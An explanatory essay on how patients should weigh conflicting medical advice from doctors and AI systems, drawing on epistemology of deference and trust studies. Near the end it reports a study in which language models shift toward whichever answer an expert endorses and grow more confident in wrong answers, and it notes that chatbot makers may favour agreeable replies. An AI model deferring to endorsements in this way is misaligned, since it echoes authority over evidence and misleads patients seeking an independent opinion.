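# How laypeople defer when medical experts disagree, and what this implies for AI advice

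## The patient's problem when doctors disagree

Most people who receive medical advice cannot check it for themselves, so they accept it because a doctor gave it. Philosophers and psychologists use "deference" to mean accepting a claim or following advice because of who gives it. Deferring is fairly easy with one doctor but much harder when two medical experts give opposite advice, or when a doctor advises one thing and an AI system another. *Authority or Autonomy?*, by Worsnip, Lane and Napolitano, distinguishes the question of when people ought to defer to experts, which philosophers have mostly studied, from the question of when people are willing to, which psychologists have mostly studied. Few researchers have combined the two sets of answers.

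Anna, an invented patient, is 61 and has leg pain because the canal around her spinal nerves has narrowed. A surgeon advises an operation this spring and warns of lasting nerve damage. An equally qualified doctor advises physiotherapy and six months of waiting, citing the risks of surgery and patients who improve without it. Anna understands both explanations but still cannot tell who is right, because that depends on how good the trials are and how closely the patients in them resemble her.

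Anna is a layperson, someone without the training to judge a medical claim on its merits. She would still be one if she were a professor of engineering. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, an article on conflicting expert testimony, makes the same point about experts in other fields, and ranks settling the experts' debate oneself as the least palatable response. Part of the reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how things work far better than they do.

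Both of Anna's doctors are epistemic authorities for her, meaning that she has good reason to think they are more likely than she is to be right about medicine. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, ties this kind of authority to a person's favourable relation to things such as true belief, knowledge and understanding. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, adds that authority is a relation between two people, whereas "expert" describes someone's standing more generally. A junior doctor can be an authority for Anna but not for the surgeon. Some philosophers defend preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons on a question, but a patient whose two authorities disagree still has to choose between them.

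Deferring to no one is hardly an option either. Brown observes that patients are usually unwell and may be anxious, and that health professionals control access to prescription medicines and other care. But patients need not defer on everything. In Brown's example, a man who agrees to a vasectomy has to know that it will leave him infertile, but he doesn't need to know the biomechanics of sperm production. Anna can likewise leave questions about the nerves to her doctors and decide for herself how much pain she would put up with to avoid an operation. Some of what looks like a medical disagreement between her doctors may really be about that question, on which she is not a layperson.

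### Four kinds of conflict

Anna has two doctors who disagree about one patient. This is probably the easiest kind of disagreement to investigate, because she can ask each doctor to respond to the other, check that both have seen the same scan, or go to a third doctor.

Professional bodies can also disagree about policy, such as the age at which screening should begin, and US health bodies have split over vaccine recommendations. Such advice is meant for a whole population, so neither side has examined the person who has to act on it. She cannot ask one committee to answer the other, and may instead ask who appointed the members.

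The credentialled dissenter is a doctor or professor with real qualifications who rejects what nearly all colleagues accept. A layperson can compare the number of experts on each side, which doesn't help when one doctor disagrees with another, but she can't dismiss the dissenter for lack of a degree. Brown discusses definitions on which an expert is whoever the community regards as one, and finds them unappealing because any convincing quack would qualify. Other definitions require an expert to hold many more true beliefs about the field than most people do. These exclude the quack, but a layperson can't tell how many of a doctor's beliefs about medicine are true. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports a psychology experiment and two replications on a related conflict, in which someone disputes a scientist's claim. The researchers varied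 whether that person had expertise in the subject and whether they had a conflict of interest.

A doctor and an AI system can also disagree. "AI advice" covers two different things. Patients type symptoms, test results or a doctor's recommendation into a chatbot and get an answer in ordinary language. Clinicians use diagnostic tools, such as software that marks a suspected tumour on a scan. The patient can read the chatbot's advice but cannot judge whether it is medically sound. A radiologist is trained to recheck the scan and can overrule the software. The radiologist's patient may never hear about the software, and so may not know if the doctor she defers to has deferred to it.

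### Judging the claim and judging the source

If Anna read the surgical trials to judge whether they support an operation, she would be doing first-hand evaluation, which means judging a claim by its content and evidence. Asking where each doctor trained, or whether the surgeon earns more by operating, would be second-hand evaluation, which means judging a claim by its source. The observable features she would use for this, such as a title, a hospital's name or a confident manner, are called source cues. *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information* (Bielik and Krell, 2025) uses the same two terms and argues for a further step, in which people examine how their own biases and experiences affect what they take from a source.

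Several writers hold that laypeople have to judge claims mainly by their source. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* cites Bromme and Goldman for the view that most people may have to decide whom to trust before they can determine what is true. *Exploring laypeople's epistemic beliefs about medicine* argues that patients cannot learn the biology and chemistry needed to assess an expert's claims, which makes the credibility of the source more important.

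People also report behaving this way. Bromme, Thomm and Wolf (2015), in *From Understanding to Deference*, interviewed 21 laypeople and 20 people with an intermediate level of knowledge about a conflict between medical experts. Both groups named significantly more ways of checking the source than ways of assessing the claim from their own understanding. This was true even of the group with some knowledge, although a little training might be expected to send people back to the evidence. The study is small, however, and what people say in an interview may differ from what they do when they are ill.

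Evidence also suggests that people drop second-hand evaluation when they should not. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which laypeople read arguments for medical claims. Some versions were full of technical terms, and others translated those terms into familiar words. The medicine was equally complex in both. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert. Later studies found the effect even when the source was obviously not credible. In the paper's own study, 43 students who already held firm views on the causes of climate change read texts on the subject. An easy text had this effect only when it supported what the reader already believed. So if Anna hopes to avoid an operation, a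 clear and friendly page in favour of waiting could make her feel that she has checked its medical claims just because she understood it.

### How people rate an expert's trustworthiness

Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, divide what people look for in a source into expertise (whether the person knows the subject), integrity (whether the person is honest and follows the standards of the profession) and benevolence (whether the person cares about other people's interests). In their questionnaire, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, people rate one particular expert on 14 pairs of opposite adjectives, each on a seven-point scale. Six pairs measure expertise (such as competent–incompetent), four measure integrity (such as honest–dishonest) and four measure benevolence (such as considerate–inconsiderate).

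The researchers asked 237 people to read an invented blog post, in which a scientist described his research on a made-up drug for improving mental performance, and then to rate him on 18 pairs of adjectives. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, sorted the adjectives into the three dimensions. After the researchers dropped four pairs that fitted badly, the grouping held in a second sample of 345 people recruited at university lectures. The dimensions overlap, most of all integrity and benevolence, which had a correlation of .71 in the second sample.

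In a third study, 137 participants read short descriptions of six people who might have written a neurology post and rated each one, with higher scores meaning more trustworthy. A third-semester medical student scored 3.80 on expertise, and an internationally known professor scored 6.37. A neurologist who had withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results scored 2.40 on integrity, compared with 5.93 for one who belonged to an initiative for publishing all materials and data. The neurologist who withheld findings also scored lower on expertise (4.75 against 5.90), although nothing in the description suggested that he knew less neurology. If patients react the same way, learning that the surgeon profits from operations might make Anna think he is less skilled as well as less impartial.

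This matters most when advisers have the same qualifications. Their expertise ratings may then be equal, and Anna's choice would depend on the other two dimensions. Hendriks and colleagues note that laypeople need to consider more than expertise, because expertise is hard to assess without background knowledge. But their participants were mostly young, female and well educated, and none had to choose between two experts who contradicted each other. The researchers also left open whether a high rating leads anyone to follow the expert's advice.

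### Trust, deference and compliance

Trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on someone when things could go wrong. Compliance is the act of doing what an adviser recommends. Deference concerns the reason for accepting the advice. Anna might trust the surgeon completely but refuse the operation because she is afraid of the anaesthetic. Or she might wait six months, as the second doctor recommends, only because the surgeon has no free date. A doctor who follows a colleague's recommendation after checking the scan complies without deferring. *Deference done better*, a paper in formal philosophy, defines deference more strictly, as preferring to make any decision using the other person's opinions instead of one's own.

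Researchers who study AI advice usually use "reliance" to describe behaviour and distinguish it from trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) follows earlier work in treating overreliance as an action, not a feeling. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers on a trust questionnaire with how often they followed an AI system's recommendation and found a correlation of .425, which means trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. A poll that asks patients whether they trust chatbots is therefore weak evidence about whether they do what chatbots recommend.

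### Telling good advice from bad

Overreliance means following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. One cause of overreliance on machines is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites evidence of both errors, with some people following AI advice over expert recommendations even against clear evidence, and others continuing to reject correct AI predictions that came with explanations. Calibrated reliance means following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

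Suppose an adviser, human or machine, gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Ben and Clara both trust this adviser. The table's last column assumes that each case offers only two options, so anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the right choice.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Advice followed in all | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 90 | 74 |
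| Clara | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 76 | 88 |
| Someone who always follows | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 100 | 80 |

Ben and Clara each underrely in 8 cases, rejecting advice that is right, but Ben overrelies in 18 cases and Clara in 4. Ben rejects one piece of advice in ten whether it is right or wrong, so he makes fewer right choices than someone who always follows the adviser. Clara does better than the adviser alone. A researcher who counted only how often people follow advice would record 90 cases for Ben and 76 for Clara, and might well conclude that Clara trusts the adviser too little.

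Real people can fall well short of Clara. In an experiment on AI advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed right advice 69.9% of the time and overrode wrong advice only 40.0% of the time. When the advice came with explanations, the figures were 74.6% and 37.7%. The difference in overriding is small enough to be chance. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI, but there was no sign that they made people better at spotting its mistakes.

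Counts like these leave out what a person would have chosen without advice. If Clara already meant to wait and the adviser recommends waiting, her choice matches the advice even though the advice didn't influence it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which address this by having participants decide before they see the advice and then letting them change their minds. Researchers can then count how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to right advice (relative AI reliance), and how often people who began with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). The procedure suits tasks on which people can form their own view, but a patient like Anna may have no first answer.

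All of these measures also require knowing which advice was right, and researchers need many cases where they know this to measure calibration. They can use quiz questions or old scans whose diagnosis later became certain, but they can hardly ever use disagreements between two doctors about a living patient. Anna has only one decision to make, and if she has the operation and recovers, she will not find out whether waiting would have worked as well.

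## When it is reasonable to defer to an expert or an AI system

Anna has to judge her doctors on what she can learn before she chooses. Philosophers have long doubted that a layperson can do this. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a harder case, in which two advisers contradict each other and both may well be real experts.

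The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts "blind", a conclusion Goldman wanted to avoid. In Hardwig's view, Anna can learn the truth from a good doctor but has no good reasons of her own for trusting that doctor over the other one. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. The question is whether a patient can make similar checks on a doctor.

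### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman proposes that a novice should judge experts by their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Only experiments can show which cues people actually use. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that all five are good signs of a reliable expert, but argues that a novice needs some of the missing expertise to interpret them properly.

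Anna could first ask each doctor to answer the other's arguments and see who does it better. Levy objects that smooth answers show familiarity with a subject and skill in talking about it, and that a well-prepared debater will outperform a real expert who debates badly. A surgeon who explains the same operation to patients every week, for example, has had a lot of practice at explaining it convincingly.

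Levy thinks agreement among other experts is more useful, because an expert whose colleagues agree with her is less likely to have made a mistake. Novices can also observe it fairly easily, through news reports or citation counts. But dissenters can usually name experts who agree with them, and novices then have to work out whether those people are experts too. Dissenters can also say that the majority formed through pressure or imitation, which novices will find hard to rule out.

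Checking credentials rules out many quacks but does little to help a layperson choose between two licensed specialists. In *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, Levy and Julian Savulescu give an example from 2020, when nobody could have used credentials to choose between Neil Ferguson and John Ioannidis. Ferguson, whose modelling influenced British lockdown policy, headed a centre for infectious disease analysis at Imperial College London. Ioannidis, the best-known critic of heavy restrictions, was one of the most cited medical researchers in the world.

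Interests are easier to discover when they involve money. If the surgeon earns more by operating, Anna has a reason for caution, although surgeons with that incentive also recommend operations to people who need them. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* (2025) mentions other incentives, namely reputation, career progress and popularity within a group, and notes that it may be hard to tell how much these affect the truth of what an expert claims.

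A track record comes closest to the juror's eyesight test, but patients can seldom get one they can interpret. A surgeon who accepts the most difficult cases may have worse results than a less skilled colleague who turns them away, and correcting for the difficulty of the cases takes medical knowledge.

The vaccine paper tests Goldman's list on a real disagreement. In September 2021 the committee that advises the British government on vaccination declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it considered the margin of benefit too small given the uncertainty about heart inflammation. Officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended the vaccines for the same age group. A parent could not judge the statistics, both sides had strong credentials and plenty of supporters, and their records may not have differed much. The British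 government authorised the vaccines a few days later, partly to avoid disrupting schools, so the parent also had to notice that some experts were answering a wider question than others.

Levy concludes from difficulties like these that people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. Someone who trusts her national health service can use its register to find a good doctor, but someone who thinks the service is corrupt will treat the same register as a list of people to avoid. Levy therefore expects the criteria to fail people who have no idea whom to trust, or who already trust the wrong side. Anna is better placed because she has good reason to trust the system that licensed both her doctors, but the two score similarly on the criteria she can apply with confidence.

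### What a second doctor's agreement is worth

Anna's obvious next step is to ask a third doctor. How much this helps depends on whether the doctors reach their views independently. Suppose each doctor is right 80% of the time, there are only two options, and Anna starts with no view of her own. Two doctors recommend surgery and one recommends waiting.

If the three judge independently, the chance of this pattern is 0.128 when surgery is right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 0.032 when waiting is right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of surgery, the same as if a single expert had recommended it, because the dissenting opinion cancels one of the two for surgery.

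Now suppose the second doctor merely repeats the first. Her opinion adds nothing, so Anna effectively has one doctor on each side, and the odds are even. They would stay even if ten more doctors repeated the first. Goldman's example, which the vaccine paper quotes, is a community whose members uncritically agree with a single leader. Most real cases probably lie between full independence and pure repetition, as in the middle row below.

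| How the second doctor reaches her view | Chance of this pattern if surgery is right | Chance if waiting is right | Odds for surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 0.128 | 0.032 | 4 to 1 |
| Repeats the first doctor half the time, otherwise judges independently | 0.144 | 0.096 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Always repeats the first doctor | 0.160 | 0.160 | Even |

Doctors can also make the same mistake without ever speaking to each other. Brown argues that published clinical research systematically overestimates the benefits of treatments and underestimates their harms. Two surgeons who learned from the same overoptimistic trials may both recommend an operation that Anna doesn't need. This affects the odds much as if one had copied the other.

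Anna can check some of this. She can ask whether the second doctor read the first one's letter before examining her, or she can withhold the letter. But she can't check how far their training and reading overlap, and Levy thinks outsiders generally can't judge such things. Scientists constantly have to rely on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and a laboratory researcher often can't repeat a co-author's part of the work. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, and recognizing when there is too much requires knowledge of the field.

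In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general. The calculation above assumes that Anna already knows the first doctor is right 80% of the time, and the principle might fail if she doesn't. If the second doctor follows the first because of years of seeing the first doctor's patients do well, that is some evidence that the first doctor is good, though much less than an independent examination would give Anna.

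### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about what a patient should do with her own opinion once she has found an authority. Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, on which the authority's judgement replaces the patient's own reasons, and Arnon Keren defends a version of this view. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the main argument for preemption, which is based on track records. If someone is reliably better than you at a kind of question, mixing your reasons with theirs will tend to make you less accurate.

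Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a patient on 60%, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions they will disagree on about 42, with the doctor right on 36 of those and the patient on 6. If the patient overrode the doctor in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she would gain 3 right answers and lose 18.

But the patient may be able to pick out some of the 6. She may know that she once reacted badly to an anaesthetic and that this isn't in her notes. Preemption seems to require her to set this aside along with her hunches, although a defender could reply that she should tell the doctor and then defer. Brown reports a further objection from Jennifer Lackey, that preemption requires novices to accept an authority's beliefs even when they are clearly false or outrageous. Lackey also argues that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities, because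 they find it hard to reassess the authorities they have learned to trust.

On Lackey's total-evidence view, experts are advisers whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else one knows. She allows that people sometimes know so little about a subject that they will almost inevitably defer, but holds that they should "never entirely screen off" their own reasons. Christoph Jäger adds that if a layperson finds that an expert shares her belief for the same reasons, she has learned that her reasons were good, and it would be odd to discard them then.

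For patients, the total-evidence view seems better, mainly because they nearly always know things about their own bodies and lives that a doctor may have missed. The calculation still suggests that a patient should override a doctor only when she can point to something specific the doctor hasn't taken into account. A strong feeling that the doctor is wrong isn't enough. When two authorities conflict, the total-evidence view lets Anna weigh one against the other, but she still needs evidence of Goldman's kind to decide how much weight each deserves.

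Laypeople can weigh the evidence in this sense without settling the medical question themselves. Levy and Savulescu argue that laypeople usually have only a big-picture grasp of the science, while experts tend to disagree about details that take specialised training to assess. Even a reader who can follow a scientific paper has to trust that the background research it cites is sound and that nobody has withheld opposing results for bad reasons.

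They are also wary of compromising between experts' recommendations. If one doctor recommends a course of antibiotics and another recommends none, both may agree that half the dose would be worse than either option. A layperson can reasonably be less confident when experts disagree, but it doesn't follow that she should choose a treatment halfway between their recommendations. It may take an expert to know when a compromise is safe. Anna could ask her two doctors whether a smaller operation or a shorter wait would make sense, and if they both say no, she should accept that.

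Levy and Savulescu think non-experts should defer when the science is settled, as it is on the efficacy of vaccines, because many research groups with different methods and biases have tested the consensus over time. Early in the pandemic there was no such consensus, and they thought governments would do least badly by following well-chosen advisory bodies. Anna's case probably includes both settled and unsettled questions. Her doctors may agree about what the operation involves and how often it causes nerve damage, and disagree only about whether someone like her should have it now. She can defer to them on everything they agree about.

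### Deferring without giving up control

Brown gives three reasons why a patient who accepts an expert's advice on trust can still be making her own decision. First, to act on their values, people need true beliefs, and asking an expert is often the best way to get them. Second, autonomy doesn't require independence from other people. Relatives, for example, can help a patient work out what she cares about. Third, a doctor's testimony is a kind of evidence, so a patient who relies on it because she has judged the doctor competent and well-meaning is still governing her own beliefs.

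Brown has more doubts about the quality of the testimony. She cites studies that asked doctors three simple numerical questions, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000. Between 28% and 40% of the doctors got at least one wrong. Other studies found that many doctors misjudge how likely a patient with a positive screening test is to have the disease. A patient who doesn't know this will give medical advice too much weight, which in Brown's view reduces her autonomy. But deferring is usually still the better choice for a patient who knows about these errors, because she probably understands the medicine less well than her doctor does. Brown suggests a second opinion as one remedy, and the independence calculation shows when that would help most.

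### A model of competence and interests

In *Should one trust experts?*, Duijf (2021) presents a simple model of two of these considerations, an expert's competence and her interests. A layperson chooses between two options, one of which serves her interests better. On her own, she would pick that option with probability L. The expert can tell which option better serves the expert's own interests with probability E, which is higher than L. Their interests coincide with probability α.

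When their interests coincide, the expert's advice is right for the layperson with probability E. When they conflict, what is best for the expert is wrong for the layperson, who gets good advice only if the expert makes a mistake, with probability 1 − E. The layperson should therefore defer if

L ≤ αE + (1 − α)(1 − E).

Duijf illustrates this with a general practitioner who is right 90% of the time and whose interests match the patient's 80% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the patient should defer if her own competence is below 74%. Duijf made up these figures for the example, and nobody has measured them in real doctors.

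In this model, even if the practitioner never made a mistake, her advice would be right for the patient only 80% of the time, because their interests would still differ in one case out of five. Raising the alignment of their interests from 80% to 90% without changing her skill would help slightly more, making her advice right 82% of the time. If their interests coincided less than half the time, a more skilled expert would give worse advice, because she would be better at finding the option that suits her rather than the patient.

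An expert can have a conflict of interests in Duijf's sense without greed or bad faith, by being wrong about what the other person wants. The 2015 British legal case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, which Brown describes, is an example. An obstetrician did not tell a pregnant woman about the risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, because she expected the woman to ask for a caesarean and thought that a caesarean would not be in the woman's interest. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left with cerebral palsy.

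Duijf also shows that a track record cannot separate an expert's competence from the alignment of their interests with the layperson's. An expert with perfectly aligned interests who is right 60% of the time gives exactly as much good advice as an infallible expert whose interests align 60% of the time. Even if the layperson knows the expert's competence, she would need many cases to estimate the alignment. Suppose an expert with a competence of 80% gives good advice in seven cases out of ten. The chance of exactly that result is 18% if the alignment is 60%, and 26% if it is 80%, so the result hardly favours either. If Anna only wants to know whether to follow the advice, the overall rate of good advice is enough. The distinction matters more when the topic changes, because a surgeon whose errors come from a preference for operating may be an excellent source on painkillers.

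The model treats an expert's advice as equally reliable whatever the expert recommends. This simplification matters in Anna's case because a surgeon who likes to operate is biased towards surgery, whether or not the patient needs it. Advice that goes against an adviser's known leaning is much stronger evidence than advice that agrees with it. Suppose the surgeon recommends surgery to 95% of the patients who need it and 50% of those who don't, and that half of all her patients need it. If she recommends operating, the odds that the patient needs surgery are only about 2 to 1. If she advises against it, the odds that the patient doesn't need it are 10 to 1.

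A bigger gap for this report is that the model includes only one expert. Suppose Anna's own competence is 60% and each of her two doctors gives good advice 74% of the time. Under the formula, she should defer to either one before she hears from them. If they then contradict each other, and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be right. Their opinions cancel out, leaving only Anna's own 60% to break the tie, so by this arithmetic she should now follow her own judgement.

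This result holds only if Anna formed her opinion independently of both doctors, but her opinion may well come from what they told her or from a wish to avoid the operation. Levy and Savulescu would add that a layperson's view on a question that divides experts may be no more reliable than chance.

If the doctors differ, the same method can rank them. Suppose the surgeon's competence is 95% and her alignment with Anna's interests is 70%, so her advice is right 68% of the time. The other doctor's figures are 85% and 90%, so that doctor's advice is right 78% of the time. When they disagree, the less skilled doctor is more likely to be right, by odds of about 5 to 3. Anna couldn't put such precise numbers on her doctors, but the example shows why the more accomplished expert isn't always the better one to follow.

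### Treating an AI system as an authority

The formula does not require the adviser to be human. Lange argues that some AI systems may already qualify as epistemic authorities because they give useful advice, some outperform human experts at narrow tasks, and the gap between such a system and its user resembles the gap between a doctor and a patient. Users often cannot follow how the system reaches its output, but most patients can't follow their doctor's reasoning either.

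Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons, which would exclude current AI systems if they have no beliefs. Lange finds it very plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject the requirement. His argument will probably not persuade people who accept the requirement. A patient, however, needs to know whether the system's output is more likely to be right than her own opinion, so the dispute matters less for her decision.

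Lange then asks whether users should let such a system's output replace their own reasons. He thinks the objections to preemption are stronger here than with people, although the argument from track records also seems stronger, because a machine does not get tired and has no career to protect. Users may assume that a system with impressive results has already considered everything they know. They may also find it harder to notice errors, because the system doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. And if it returns a verdict without reasons, a doctor who gives up her own reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it.

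The second and third of these objections apply more to a diagnostic tool that prints a score than to a chatbot, since chatbots do express doubt and give reasons. But a user can't easily tell whether the doubt appears in the answers that are wrong, or whether the reasons had anything to do with how the system arrived at its answer.

Lange's own proposal is a total-evidence view with a default. The user defers to a recognised AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

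- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this looks like preemption with exceptions, since a user who meets none of the conditions defers. A clinician can also apply it much more easily than a patient can. A radiologist may know that the software's developers tested it only on adults and that she is reading a child's scan. Anna would need to know whether her surgeon and a chatbot are "comparably reliable", which is close to the question she started with. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the requirements for an authority, and that narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come nearest.

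### Whether clinicians have a duty to defer

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) cites Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens for the claim that doctors would have an epistemic obligation to defer to AI systems that surpass them in key clinical tasks, or at least to bring their judgements into line with the system's, and he quotes Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch to similar effect. This obligation depends on the system being better than doctors, and when Hatherley wrote, there was little evidence of that. A review he cites searched 31,587 articles and found only 14 that compared AI systems and clinicians on the same test data. There are far more comparisons now, but a system that beats doctors on average may still be worse than a particular doctor on a particular kind of patient.

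Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a radiologist 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the odds favour the system by 9 to 4, so the radiologist should defer. Now suppose a second radiologist of equal skill examines the scan without knowing either conclusion, and agrees with the first. The odds become 16 to 9 in favour of the two radiologists, even though each is less accurate than the system. Lange credits Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel with a similar argument for using human second opinions to resolve disagreements between AI systems and human experts. The arithmetic supports their argument as long as the two radiologists don't tend to make the same mistakes.

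A general duty to defer would also disadvantage patients. If radiologists always followed the system, their agreement would be no further evidence that it was right, just as a doctor who always repeats a colleague's opinion adds no evidence for it. A patient would believe that the radiologist and the system had each examined her scan and reached the same conclusion, when in effect only the system had assessed it.

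### Reliance and trust

Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. He contrasts a burglar who merely relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a man in chronic pain who trusts his doctor of fifteen years. On several well-known philosophical accounts, trust includes a belief that the other person has goodwill or takes one's interests into account, and Hatherley says AI systems have no motives. On other accounts, trusting someone places an obligation on them, and it would make no sense to blame a machine for failing to meet it. When an AI system misses a fatal illness, people look to hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible.

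Hatherley's argument does not show that deferring to an AI system is unreasonable. Duijf's model requires only that the advice tends to serve the layperson's interests, and he notes that interests can align even when the expert makes no attempt to find out what they are. A patient could accept everything Hatherley says and still follow the adviser that is more often right. His argument matters more for the protections that come with a doctor's advice. A doctor who knows that Anna is relying on her may call when a test result looks odd, and the doctor is accountable for her own mistakes. A patient who replaces the doctor with a chatbot loses those protections unless some person or company provides them.

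### Goldman's sources applied to a chatbot

When Anna types her two doctors' recommendations into a chatbot, she gains a third adviser. She can assess it with the same questions Goldman recommends for assessing the doctors.

A chatbot's arguments are probably the weakest guide to its reliability. Levy worried that a skilled debater can make either side sound right, and a chatbot can do this on request. Anna could ask for the best case for surgery and then for waiting, and would probably find both convincing. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compares texts by human experts, human non-experts and language models, using a ratio meant to separate claims that rest on identifiable evidence from claims that only sound as if they do. Experts scored 0.267, language models 0.217 and non-experts 0.172. The difference between the models and the non-experts was not statistically significant, even though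 the models were instructed to deal honestly with uncertainty. A reader who takes a polished explanation as a sign of expertise could therefore easily overrate a chatbot.

A general chatbot has no medical degree and no licence that could be revoked. The nearest thing it has to a credential is an appraisal by people qualified to test it, such as a score on medical exam questions or a regulator's clearance for a specific tool. But exam questions include the facts needed to answer them, while a patient may leave out an important symptom. A high exam score doesn't show that the chatbot would ask about it.

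A chatbot has a real advantage over a surgeon because it earns nothing from the operation. Lange mentions freedom from economic and social pressure as part of the appeal of AI authorities. But the company that built the chatbot does have interests. It may want users to enjoy the conversation and come back, which could favour agreeable answers, and it may want to avoid lawsuits, which could favour telling everyone to see a doctor. Anna can find out how her surgeon earns money much more easily than how these interests affected a chatbot's training.

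The track record could be the strongest of the five. Researchers can test one system on thousands of cases with known answers, which they could never do with one doctor. But companies replace their models often, so a published result may describe a version that Anna isn't using. A system that is accurate overall may also do poorly on her condition. Her own experience is an even weaker guide, because the questions on which she could tell that the chatbot was right were probably easy.

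A chatbot is most likely to mislead Anna when she relies on agreement between answers. Suppose it is right on 80% of questions like hers, and she asks it five times and gets the same answer each time. If the answers came from five independent, equally accurate advisers, the odds that they were right would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1. But they all come from one model, which will tend to repeat any error about spinal surgery from its training. If the model would give the same answer every time, the four repetitions add no information and the odds are still 4 to 1.

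Asking a chatbot the same question again can expose a slip that occurs in only one answer, because chatbots usually have some randomness in how they produce text. If the five answers differ, Anna has learned that she shouldn't rely on any one of them. Their agreement would show only that the model is consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. Chatbots from different companies should be somewhat more independent, but their developers probably trained them on much of the same internet text, including the flawed medical research that Brown describes. Experiments could test whether people allow for this when several AI advisers agree.

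A chatbot's answer may also not be independent of the doctor's. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports tests in which language models answered questions after reading that someone had endorsed one of the answers. The models shifted towards the endorsed answer, and they shifted more when the endorser was presented as more expert. When a highly expert source endorsed a wrong answer, the models made more errors and were more confident in them. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering were about as susceptible as the others.

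So if Anna tells a chatbot that her surgeon recommends an operation and asks whether this is right, a favourable answer may partly repeat the surgeon's opinion, as the second doctor does in the middle row of the table. She would get a more independent opinion by describing her symptoms and scan results and leaving out what either doctor said. But the surgeon's letter may contain findings the chatbot needs, so she would have to copy those out and omit the recommendation.

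## What people say they do when medical authorities conflict

Goldman's list sets out what Anna could ask about her advisers. To learn what people actually ask, researchers have mostly used interviews and polls, which record what people say they do or think they would do.

In the interview study by Bromme and colleagues, even the medical students, like the laypeople, named more ways of checking the source than of judging the claim. One reason may be that medical students see more clearly than laypeople how much they would have to learn to settle the dispute. Bromme and colleagues conclude that deferring to someone else's expertise in such conflicts is "rather the rule than the exception".

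A count of strategies is limited evidence for that conclusion, partly because there are more ways to check a source than a claim. Anna could look up the surgeon's training, sources of income and reputation among colleagues. She might list all three in an interview but still base her decision on the one medical argument that made sense to her. With about 20 people in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate difference between students and laypeople.

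The interviewees also attributed the experts' disagreement to how tentative medical knowledge is, to the experts as people and to how science works as an institution.

### Why people think experts disagree

How Anna explains her doctors' disagreement could affect whom she follows. If she attributes it to money, she has a reason to discount the surgeon's advice. If she thinks one of the doctors is incompetent, she might compare their training. If she thinks the question is just hard, she should probably be less confident in both.

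Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked 605 US adults to read about a real scientific dispute over dark matter, marijuana or rising sea levels. The participants then rated 30 possible causes of scientific disagreement from 1 (never a cause) to 5 (almost always a cause). Factor analysis sorted the causes into three groups:

- interests and values, such as the chance of money and promotion, or political beliefs;
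- process and competence, such as different research methods, or differences in experience;
- complexity and uncertainty, such as a topic too unpredictable for definite answers.

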